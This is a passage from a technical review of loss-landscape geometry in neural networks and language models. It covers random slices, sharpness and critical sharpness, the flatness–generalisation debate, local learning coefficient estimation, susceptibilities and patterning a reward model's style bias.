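If the Qwen3-8B slices used this format, some of their roughness comes from rounding. The paper also found that training with ε = 0.00001 never improved the model, which would fit this explanation because a step that small leaves most weights above 0.004 unchanged. But the estimates can't be all noise, because a training method that relies on such loss differences reached 94.7% accuracy on SST-2. Repeating the measurement with a larger ε would help separate rounding error from real curvature, because doubling ε leaves the measured value of a real curvature roughly unchanged but cuts the effect of a fixed error in the losses to a quarter.

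### Why random slices miss rare directions

Even a perfectly measured random slice contains almost no information about a few unusually steep directions. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and let u be a random direction of length 1, with components u₁, …, u_d along the corresponding eigenvectors. The curvature along u is

λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λ_d u_d²

The squares add up to 1, so by symmetry each is 1/d on average. The expected curvature is therefore the average eigenvalue, (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of the Hessian, so this is the trace divided by d. In the three-point landscape it is (4.77 + 0.56)/2, or 2.67.

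Noise of size α on every weight raises the loss by about ½α² times the trace, as long as the surface is shaped like a bowl. The 127-million-weight model fits this well when α is small. Doubling α from 0.005 to 0.01 quadrupled the rise in loss from 0.02 to 0.08 nats, which gives a trace of about 1,600. The early part of the curve gives only this sum of the model's 127 million curvatures.

Suppose a model has d = 10⁹ parameters, and its Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10⁴ and all the others equal to 10⁻³. The curvature along the steep direction is then ten million times the curvature along any of the others. The small eigenvalues add up to 10⁶ and the large one adds 10⁴, so the expected curvature along a random direction is 0.00101 instead of 0.00100. That 1% increase is too small to notice in a plot. Plotting another random direction rarely helps, because the steep direction adds more than 10%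 to the curvature in fewer than two random directions out of a thousand. Yet a move of length 0.02 along the steep direction raises the loss by 2 nats, while a typical random move of the same length raises it by 0.0000002.

Going further out doesn't solve the problem either. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with α = 0.003 moves the weights a total distance of 250, but typically only 0.003 along any direction fixed in advance, so a cliff 0.01 away in that direction would not show up. Chen and colleagues prove that a basin limits the damage in every direction, including the worst, if one averages the model's score over random noise. For Qwen2.5-7B, this guarantee holds only up to a distance of about 0.01, while fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14.

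Statistics on many random directions have the same blind spot. Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions are flat for Qwen2.5-7B's safety score at a certain noise level. They used a sample size of 100,000, but a claim of that strength needs far fewer directions. If only 90% of directions were flat, the chance of drawing 44 flat ones in a row would be 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.0097. So 44 flat directions out of 44 are enough to support "over 90%" at 99% confidence. (The two-sided interval that Chen and colleagues use would take 51.)

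The claim is correct, but it has no bearing on the specific direction that an attacker or a fine-tuning run will take. With a billion weights, fewer than one in 10^66,000 directions are even one degree closer to it than perpendicular, so no feasible sample would contain any.

Li and colleagues note that if a random slice curves downwards, the full surface must do so somewhere. But because their plots show averages, the full surface can also curve downwards where the slice looks like a bowl. They therefore computed the largest and the most negative eigenvalue at each point of their plots. Where the surface looked like a bowl, the negative curvature was indeed small, in some networks less than 1% of the largest positive curvature. This check can find extremes that random directions miss because it searches for them directly.

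### Slices with more than two dimensions

A slice can follow the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues instead of random directions. These are the directions in which the loss changes fastest near the model. With three or more of them, the surface no longer fits in an ordinary plot. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a merge tree to represent it in two dimensions.

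The method simulates slowly flooding the landscape. As the water rises, a pool appears at each local minimum. Two pools meet at a saddle, and the tree records which pools joined and at what height. The difference in height between a minimum and the saddle is the barrier around that pool. This works in any number of dimensions because the computation only requires a list of which grid points are neighbours. The finished profile is a flat drawing that shows each pool as a valley, with a width that reflects the number of grid points in it. The profile preserves heights and connections but not directions or distances.

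Geniesse and colleagues used 41 points per axis, which comes to 68,921 models in three dimensions and 2.8 million in four. They applied the method to small networks trained to solve an equation for a moving wave. Networks that solved it sat in funnels, where the loss rose quickly on all sides, while those that failed sat in flatter, rougher bowls, since changing a bad model's parameters slightly doesn't make it much worse.

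In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to five dimensions in a software package. In one of their chemistry models, valleys that looked separate in three dimensions were parts of a single valley in five. An extra dimension can add paths around a ridge but never removes existing ones, so on a fine enough grid, the barrier between two given points never rises as dimensions are added. A path found in a slice also exists in the full landscape, but a barrier may have a way around it outside the slice, even when the slice has five dimensions. Extra dimensions can also reveal new dips, and Geniesse and colleagues found many more of them in four dimensions than in three.

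*Landscaper* also condenses a merge tree into one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). For each pool, it divides the barrier by the total range of losses and multiplies the result by the share of grid points in the pool. It then averages over all pools. Low values mean a smooth surface. In one training run of BERT, an older language model, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 between steps 20,000 and 40,000, while the largest eigenvalue rose from 5.5 to 24. The surface had become both simpler and steeper, which neither measure would show by itself.

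Chen, Hadler and colleagues also found that SMAD, computed on familiar data, ranked six versions of a chemistry model in almost the same order as their error on out-of-distribution data did (a rank correlation of 0.93). Six versions of one model is a small sample, and when they compared two kinds of network that predict molecular properties, SMAD had no significant relation to accuracy.

A five-dimensional grid with 11 points per axis would need 161,051 evaluations. For a billion-weight model, using the last section's assumption about the computation per evaluation, that is about a twentieth of the computation used in training. A laboratory could run this many, but 11 points per axis would miss any narrow feature.

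All these slices are flat and pass through one model. In *GlobScope*, Mustaq and Tricoche (2026) instead fit a curved surface through the weights of several separately trained models. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each model's weights into two numbers and then rebuilds the weights from them. Every point on the two-dimensional map corresponds to a complete model whose loss they can compute, and a merge tree summarises how the solutions connect. The autoencoder rebuilds the models it was given very accurately, but the surface's path between them depends on the autoencoder, and another surface through the same models could cross different ridges.

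The method is also far from ready for language models. The autoencoder needs about 256 weights for every weight of the model under study. The largest model in *Globscope* had 4.9 million weights and required 19 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would require about four terabytes.

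## Measuring curvature near a trained model

Random slices average the curvature over all directions, so they hide the few where it is highest. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is the highest curvature in any direction. Many researchers have read low sharpness as a sign that a network has learned something general.

### Finding the steepest direction

The Hessian H of a billion-weight model is too large to write down, but its product with a single direction v is a list of only 10⁹ numbers. This Hessian-vector product describes how the gradient changes when the weights move along v:

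Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

Here ∇L is the gradient and ε is a small number. The formula requires computing two gradients. Software can also get the exact product by differentiating a second time, which takes a similar amount of computation.

Power iteration finds the direction of greatest curvature by starting from any direction, multiplying it by H, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the result gradually turns toward that eigenvector. (If the most negative eigenvalue is larger in size, the result turns toward its eigenvector instead.) In the three-point landscape, H has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 3.33). Starting from (1, 0), power iteration moves to (0.71, 0.71) and then to (0.6, 0.8). The curvatures along these three directions are 2, 4.67 and 4.773, and the true maximum is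 4.775.

It converges quickly because the larger eigenvalue is more than eight times the smaller. If the second-largest eigenvalue were 95% of the largest, shrinking the second eigenvector's share to a hundredth would take about 90 rounds. The Lanczos method uses the same products but combines the directions from all rounds, so it usually needs fewer products and gives several top eigenvalues at once.

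*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains why few people do this for large language models. Fast attention code such as Flash Attention typically doesn't support second derivatives, and the iterative methods can run for hundreds of rounds and still fail to converge. Most studies have therefore used networks with about ten million weights. The formula with two gradients avoids second derivatives, but in two-byte arithmetic it has the same rounding errors as the Qwen3-8B slices.

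### Critical sharpness

A method that needs less computation uses the link between curvature and the learning rate, η. On the curve L(x) = ½ax², the slope is ax, so a gradient step moves x to (1 − ηa)x. If the curvature a exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8 and the descent converges. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the descent diverges, although the other coordinate keeps shrinking.

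Kalra and colleagues turn this around and infer the curvature from the step size at which the loss starts to rise:

1. Take the direction in which training would update the weights next.
2. Try a step size. Double it until the loss after the step exceeds the current loss, or halve it if the loss is already higher, so that two neighbouring sizes bracket the crossing.
3. Test the midpoint of the bracket and keep the half that contains the crossing. Repeat until the ends differ by less than a sixteenth.
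4. Call the midpoint of the final bracket η_c. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c.

Take L(x) = 10x², which has a curvature of 20, and start at x = 1, where the loss is 10. A first guess of 0.06 gives:

| Step size | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.0975 | 0.10125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the step | 0.4 | 19.6 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 10.5 |

The crossing lies between 0.0975 and 0.10125, and the midpoint, 0.0994, gives a critical sharpness of 20.1. During training, each search starts from the previous answer, so five or six evaluations of the loss are normally enough.

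With more than one weight, critical sharpness can differ from sharpness. If the surface is a bowl and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. It can never exceed the sharpness, but it can be much lower. In the bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, the sharpness is 20 everywhere. Critical sharpness is 19.95 at the point (1, 1), where the gradient is (20, 1), but only 1.05 at (0.05, 20), where the gradient is (1, 20). A change in critical sharpness may therefore come from a change in the gradient's direction. In small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, Kalra and colleagues saw the sharpness climb from the start while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped.

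### How sharpness changes during training

Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset and found that sharpness tends to rise as long as it is below 2/η, where η is the step size. They call this progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With ordinary step sizes, it reaches 2/η and the weights start to oscillate along the steepest direction. These oscillations would grow forever if the loss were exactly quadratic. In a real network, training enters a regime called the edge of stability, where the loss spikes and then resumes its uneven fall while sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η.

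The sharpness of such a network depends mainly on its learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, sharpness immediately began rising again, then leveled off near the new threshold of 300. They explicitly make no claim that sharpness is related to performance on new data.

Large language models usually train with Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight and averages recent gradients. The relevant curvature is then that of the landscape after the same rescaling, and the threshold is higher, at 38/η with a common setting and no weight decay. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness on public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the beginning, then rose through the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a later stage of 50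 billion tokens. The values need some caution because the researchers had to rebuild Adam's running averages, used batches 60 times smaller than the originals, and switched datasets between the two stages. These limitations do not account for a steady rise within one stage.

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the Lanczos method to measure the top eigenvalues in language models with 93 to 530 million weights. The eigenvalues started high and dropped steeply, a shift from sharp to flat that they describe as contrary to progressive sharpening. But their curves begin after the first update. They note that sharpness is extremely low at initialisation and that the first update raises it.

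The findings mostly concern different periods of training. Cohen and colleagues allow for brief falls in sharpness near the start, and across the OLMo-2 checkpoints sharpness falls early and then rises for a long time. The learning rate explains much of this pattern. It usually climbs during warm-up and decays later. The climb lowers the threshold and pushes sharpness down, while the decay raises the threshold and lets sharpness grow. Kalra and colleagues observed both effects in a model with about 100 million weights. OLMo-2's learning rate decayed for nearly all of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept theirs constant after warm-up.

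Zhou and colleagues also argue that the landscape determines the warm-up, because a high learning rate is unstable while sharpness is still high. When they cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled in every run. The landscape and the warm-up can influence each other, and these experiments don't show how much of the early fall in sharpness would happen at a constant learning rate.

### Using curvature to predict forgetting

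Curvature is more informative about a model's abilities when the direction is computed on one dataset and the loss on another. Kalra and colleagues define relative critical sharpness as 2 divided by the smallest step in the fine-tuning direction that raises the loss on other data. A high value means even a small step damages performance on those data.

One study computed updates for OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematics and DCLM, the web text from the model's pre-training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tasks. Adding web text lowered it, but when the mixture was almost all web text, the values for mathematics and general knowledge rose. The curves crossed at a web share of about 0.7, where the model could take the largest step before the loss rose on any task.

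To test the prediction, they trained the model on a billion tokens with various data mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model out of the basin of its pre-training loss. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up best inside that basin. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

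This result covers only one model and one kind of fine-tuning, but it is the most useful one on curvature here because the measurement follows the direction that training will take. However, relative critical sharpness only locates the point where a loss starts to rise, so it doesn't distinguish a rise of a thousandth of a nat from a collapse.

### Does flat mean general?

Two old arguments connect flatness with generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. The first is that new data give a slightly different loss surface, and a small shift in the surface changes the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. The second is that weights at a flat minimum can be rounded with little effect on the loss, so they can be written with fewer digits. A model with a shorter description can memorise less of the accidental detail in its training data.

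Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same function can have almost any sharpness. Take the one-neuron network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) from earlier, with one training example whose input is 1 and correct answer is 6. The squared error is (w₁w₂ − 6)², and the sharpness at any perfect solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This equals 26 at (2, 3) and about 800 at the equivalent setting (20, 0.3). Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can turn any minimum with some curvature into an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes. Measuring the volume of the flat region instead doesn't help, because every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat by that definition.

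One measure, adaptive sharpness, corrects for scale as filter normalisation does, but weight by weight. It multiplies the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| before taking the largest eigenvalue. The result for the one-neuron network is 144 at both settings. The correction also works for rescaled layers in transformers, but not for every change to the attention matrices. A classifier can lower its sharpness by becoming more confident in answers that are already right, so some versions of the measure first put the outputs on a standard scale.

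The rescaling objection shows that sharpness need not track generalisation, but it could still do so among the networks that training finds. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence that it does in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to nearly the same training loss and compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between error on new images and error on training images. Measures based on sharpness tracked the gap best overall. One that accounts for the size of the weights had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gap, meaning that it ranked about 74% of pairs of models correctly.

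However, a measure based only on a network's depth, with random guesses otherwise, would have scored 0.36. The sharpness measure did very well when models differed only in learning rate (0.76) and poorly when they differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training (0.15). Jiang and colleagues point out that a training setting can change both sharpness and generalisation without one causing the other.

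The relation largely disappeared when Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models:

| Models | Range of results | Relation to adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet | Test error from 21.8% to 37.2% | Near zero or negative: the flattest models often had the most errors |
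| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Tested on ordinary, redrawn and unusually hard images | No useful prediction on ordinary images; flatter models did worse on the others |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Nearly equal on familiar data, error from 45% to 95% on one out-of-distribution test | Rank correlation of at most 0.04 |

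The learning rate explains the CLIP result. High rates led to flatter models but also destroyed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. The BERT models are the most relevant to judging what a network has learned, because they behave similarly on familiar data but differently elsewhere. Sharpness did not help predict those differences.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the right measure depends on the data. In a simple model where each coefficient is the product of two weights, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes and another equals the largest size. A small sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is a better sign if all of them matter about equally, so choosing between the two versions requires knowing which case applies.

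Later work has not established a general rule that flatter minima generalise better. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found that weight decay and other methods against overfitting often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. In *Flatness After All?* (2025), Shoham and Mor-Yosef defend a measure that roughly counts the curved directions. It estimates the generalisation gap well under certain conditions, one of which is that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Even a good estimate of that gap applies only to new data from the same source as the training data. Language models, like the image models, can be sharper and still perform better: OLMo-2 became sharper during pre-training while its MMLU score kept improving.

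A single sharpness figure is therefore useful for choosing a learning rate, but it is poor evidence that a model has learned a general rule. Splitting the curvature by direction and relating it to particular data gives more information about what the model has learned. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They use a method called K-FAC to approximate the Hessian of each weight matrix in OLMo-2 7B from two much smaller tables, one of how the matrix's inputs vary together and one of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This lets them split each matrix into components and rank them by curvature, averaged over about 20 million tokens.

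Averaging curvature over many examples reverses the usual association between flatness and generality. The loss on a single memorised passage can curve sharply, but the steep direction is different for each passage. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in a million and zero for the rest, its average curvature is 0.0001. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example averages 1. Memorised text therefore depends more on directions that are flat in the averaged landscape, while mechanisms that many inputs share depend more on curved ones.

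Merullo and colleagues checked this by deleting the flattest components. The model then recited much less memorised text, while its logical reasoning and its ability to find facts in a supplied passage held up. Arithmetic and recall of facts from memory got worse, so the flat components also contribute to abilities that are useful beyond the training examples. The researchers used curvature to choose which components to remove, then tested the edited model to learn what those components did.

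## Measuring how far weights can vary without raising the loss

Sharpness depends only on the direction in which the loss rises fastest from a trained model's weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead provides a measure of degeneracy, which is how far the weights can vary before the loss rises.

### Degeneracy as a volume

Take all the settings of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For a few simple losses one can work it out by hand. In this table, every weight stays between −1 and 1:

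| Loss | Number of weights | Volume within ε of the minimum | Share of all settings at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 | πε | 0.008% | 1 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 2 | 4ε^½ | 1% | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 2ε^¼ | 10% | 1/4 |
| x²y² | 2 | 2ε^½ (2 + log(1/ε)) | 5.6% | 1/2 |

For x² + y², the set is a disc with radius √ε. When y has no effect, the set is a strip of width 2√ε, and the free weight adds nothing to λ. The loss x⁴ is so flat at the bottom that x can move as far as ε^¼. In the last example, which comes from Levine, the set is a cross along the two axes, and the formula for its volume includes a logarithm as well as a power of ε.

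*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss. In a regular model, where the data determine every weight separately, λ is half the number of weights, or 500 million for a billion weights. Neural networks have lower values because some weights have no effect and others can compensate for each other. With the loss (u + v)², for example, raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

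The LLC avoids two problems with curvature. A loss of x⁴ and a weight with no effect both have zero curvature at the minimum, so the Hessian doesn't distinguish them, but they contribute 1/4 and 0 to λ. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes. The one-neuron network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) is about 30 times sharper at (w₁, w₂) = (20, 0.3) than at the equivalent setting (2, 3), but its LLC is 1/2 at both.

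### Why degeneracy matters in Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning doesn't settle on a single list of weights. It starts with a probability for every setting, the prior, and multiplies each by the probability that this setting gives to the data. The share that ends up near a minimum θ* depends on the free energy of that region, which after n examples is

F = nL(θ*) + λ log n

plus smaller terms. The region with the lowest F gets the largest share. The λ log n term comes from the volume. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose most of their probability, which leaves a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

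Suppose two solutions have equal loss, but λ is lower by 10 for one of them. With n = 10⁶ examples, its free energy is lower by 10 × 13.8 = 138 nats, which makes it about 10⁶⁰ times as probable. This advantage disappears if the other solution's loss is lower by only 1.4×10⁻⁴ nats, because the loss difference is multiplied by n. With that same loss difference, the free energy of the solution with lower λ is about 100 nats lower than the other's at n = 10⁵, but more than 1,200 nats higher at n = 10⁷. Bayesian learning can therefore switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one as the data accumulate.

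The same coefficient determines how well Bayesian predictions generalise. Their expected excess loss on new data from the same source is about λ/n, so in the example, a difference of 10 in λ changes this loss by a hundred-thousandth of a nat.

These results hold for Bayesian learning. Gradient descent may find the solutions that Bayesian learning favours, but Wang and Murfet point out that this is a hypothesis, with some evidence but no proof. Levine calls it a central open question and adds that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one. A shortcut that works on the training data could well be more degenerate than the rule the network's designers wanted. The theory's standard form also assumes that examples are independent, but successive tokens of a text are not.

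### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the idea behind this as treating the neighbourhood of a checkpoint as a local Bayesian model, even though gradient descent produced the checkpoint. The usual estimator, from Edmund Lau and others, is

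λ̂ = nβ [average of L(θ) − L(θ*)]

where the average is over settings that a random walk visits around the trained weights θ*. The walk, known as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, goes as follows:

1. Start at θ*.
2. Compute the gradient g on a small batch of data.
3. Update the weights by θ ← θ − η[nβg + γ(θ − θ*)] + √(2η) ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
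4. Record the loss and repeat from step 2.

The gradient moves the walk toward lower loss, the noise moves it in random directions, and the term with γ pulls it back toward the trained weights, more strongly the farther it gets from them. The setting nβ determines how strongly the loss affects the walk relative to the noise.

The case without the tether shows why this gives λ. A long walk then visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL). For L = x², the average loss along the walk is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For L = x⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

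In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used this method on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, they ran four walks of 100 or 200 steps with batches of 32 texts. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre chip.

The tether changes the result. On a bowl-shaped surface, a direction with curvature μ contributes not 1/2 but

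½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

With these settings, a curvature of 10 contributes only 1/4, and much smaller curvatures contribute almost nothing. For the one-neuron network, the estimate would be 0.36 at (2, 3) and 0.49 at (20, 0.3). The estimates differ even though the exact coefficient is the same at both points, because the tether depends on distance in the original weights.

This also helps explain why the estimates for Pythia are only in the hundreds, a result that Urdshals and colleagues list among the serious problems with current practice. The formula above implies that the estimate cannot exceed 0.05 times the trace of the Hessian. The 127-million-weight model from the section on slices had a trace of about 1,600, so its estimate would be at most about 80, while its d/2 is more than 60 million. A low estimate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is highly degenerate.

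### How the estimates fail

Estimates of the LLC can be negative, although the LLC itself can't. The definition requires a minimum, but researchers often apply the estimator to mid-training checkpoints, where the loss still slopes. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of a straight slope with a gradient of length s. The walk moves downhill, so its average loss falls below the starting loss, and the estimate is −(nβ)²s²/γ. With the Pythia settings and s = 1, that is −3. At a saddle, the definition itself fails, because some directions lead downhill and the volume within ε no longer shrinks to zero.

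One alternative uses the variance of the loss along the walk, which requires no starting loss. On the same slope it gives +3, which looks reasonable but is just as meaningless. Noise from the small batches also adds to the variance. In Cai's experiments with small networks that classify handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected measure fell in all five training runs between passes 40 and 100, whereas the corrected measure reached a low point in mid-training and then rose.

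The choice of β affects the estimate in practice, though in principle it should cancel out. Urdshals and colleagues could not use the value that theory singles out, β = 1/log n, because it gave unstable estimates. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* computes the quadratic part of the estimate from the curvatures of Pythia-1B and finds that, over one range, raising the ratio nβ/γ a hundredfold increases the result about sixteenfold. No gap in the curvatures separates constrained directions from free ones, so the number counted as constrained depends on the settings.

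The walk can also move so far from the trained weights that the model behaves differently. A tether of γ = 300 on its own lets each weight move by about 0.06, while random changes of 0.006 reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to preserve the predictions largely determined the estimate.

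Settings that work for one network may not work for another. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻³ for the smallest Pythia model and 3×10⁻⁶ for the largest, and compared estimates only between checkpoints of the same model. The estimator gives accurate values for deep linear networks, where mathematicians can calculate the true coefficient, but no such check exists for a large transformer.

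*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) replaces the random walk with a scan along one degenerate direction. If the loss grows as x^(2k), where x is the distance from the checkpoint, the direction contributes 1/(2k), and k can be calculated from how quickly the curvature grows with x. For a direction in a real transformer block where theory gives k = 2, the scan returned 1.95. A scan along a single weight, which was the wrong direction, returned 1.26. The method therefore requires finding the right direction first, and the way to find it differs for each kind of layer.

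### Stages in the training of small transformers

Changes in the estimate during one training run may still be informative if the settings stay fixed. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a language model with about three million weights in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and divided training at the points where the curve was level, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in what the model did and how it did it.

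The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common phrases of several tokens. After that, some attention heads began to pass along information about the previous token. Other heads then began to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that had followed it. Together these heads form an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once in the prompt.

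Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The stages again coincided with changes in behaviour. The model first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of rule that were common in training. Training from other random starting weights gave similar stages. Statistics of the Hessian did not show the boundaries between stages clearly.

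The word "drives" in the title is too strong. The experiments show that most of the stages coincide with recognisable changes, but not that degeneracy causes those changes. The researchers also chose which behaviours to look for, and a small model changes in many ways during training. The result is best read as evidence that a level stretch in the LLC curve is a good place to look for a change in mechanism, though the curve doesn't identify what changed.

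### Compressibility

A degenerate model should be easier to compress. Suppose we round every weight to a grid with spacing h. One cell of the grid has volume h^d. If it has to fit into the region where the loss rises by at most ε, whose volume is about ε^λ, the number of bits per weight is about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For ε = 0.01, a regular model, with λ = d/2, would need 3.3 bits per weight, and one with half that λ would need 1.7. The argument is rough, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside a narrow region.

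Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia checkpoints to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more values to stay within that limit. Over a range of checkpoints for each model, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98).

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of the models the LLC and the number of values needed both rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that do so will be closely correlated. The researchers note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The absolute numbers also don't fit the formula, since an LLC of a few hundred in a model with billions of weights would mean less than a millionth of a bit per weight.

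Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. Models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to approximate with smaller matrices, and they tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The relation was more complicated for noise of a fixed size. When the researchers removed attention heads, the loss curves were too uneven to compare.

### How components respond to changes in the data

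A single number for the whole model can't show which part of it has changed. A susceptibility measures how one component, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here φ is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and Cov is the covariance over the settings that the random walk visits. Making the token more common shifts probability away from settings that predict it badly. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls and χ is negative. The walk thus lets us estimate, without retraining, how the component would respond to a more common token.

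Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using the attention heads of Pythia-14M. They grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the heads and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start a sentence, the values True and False, and opening brackets after a function name. Asterisks used for multiplication belong to different clusters from those used for emphasis, so the responses depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is.

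Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many parts, few of them active at once. Tokens from the same cluster still produced similar responses in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Levine cites an April 2026 follow-up report that found tens of thousands of candidate structures in Pythia-1.4B. They are candidates because a cluster shows only that the model responds similarly to certain tokens, not how it computes its predictions.

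A stronger test is to change the data and see whether the model changes as predicted. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They choose a desired change in the responses and calculate how heavily to count each training example to produce it. In a three-million-weight language model, reweighting the examples this way sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. They also used patterning to influence which of two algorithms small bracket-classifying models learned.

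Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores answers and learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. This one had learned to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs and trained again:

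| Test pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy barely changed. Using the same weights for the training pairs also reduced the bias in the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model, and partly in a Llama model.

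This is good evidence that sampling around a trained model can predict what a change in the data will do. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the researchers measured losses on a benchmark instead of how components responded. They also used the same benchmark for the target and the score. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### A test against a known circuit

All these measurements are of interest because of the claim that the shape of the loss near a model reflects the mechanism inside it. If it does, the components that a task depends on most should also have the most constrained weights. Testing this in a language model requires a mechanism identified by other means.

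The Pythia-1B study, from November 2026, examined how the model predicts the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. By switching components off and altering their outputs, the researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and other components as a circuit for this task. Part of the circuit's activations encoded which brackets were still open. Removing that part cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

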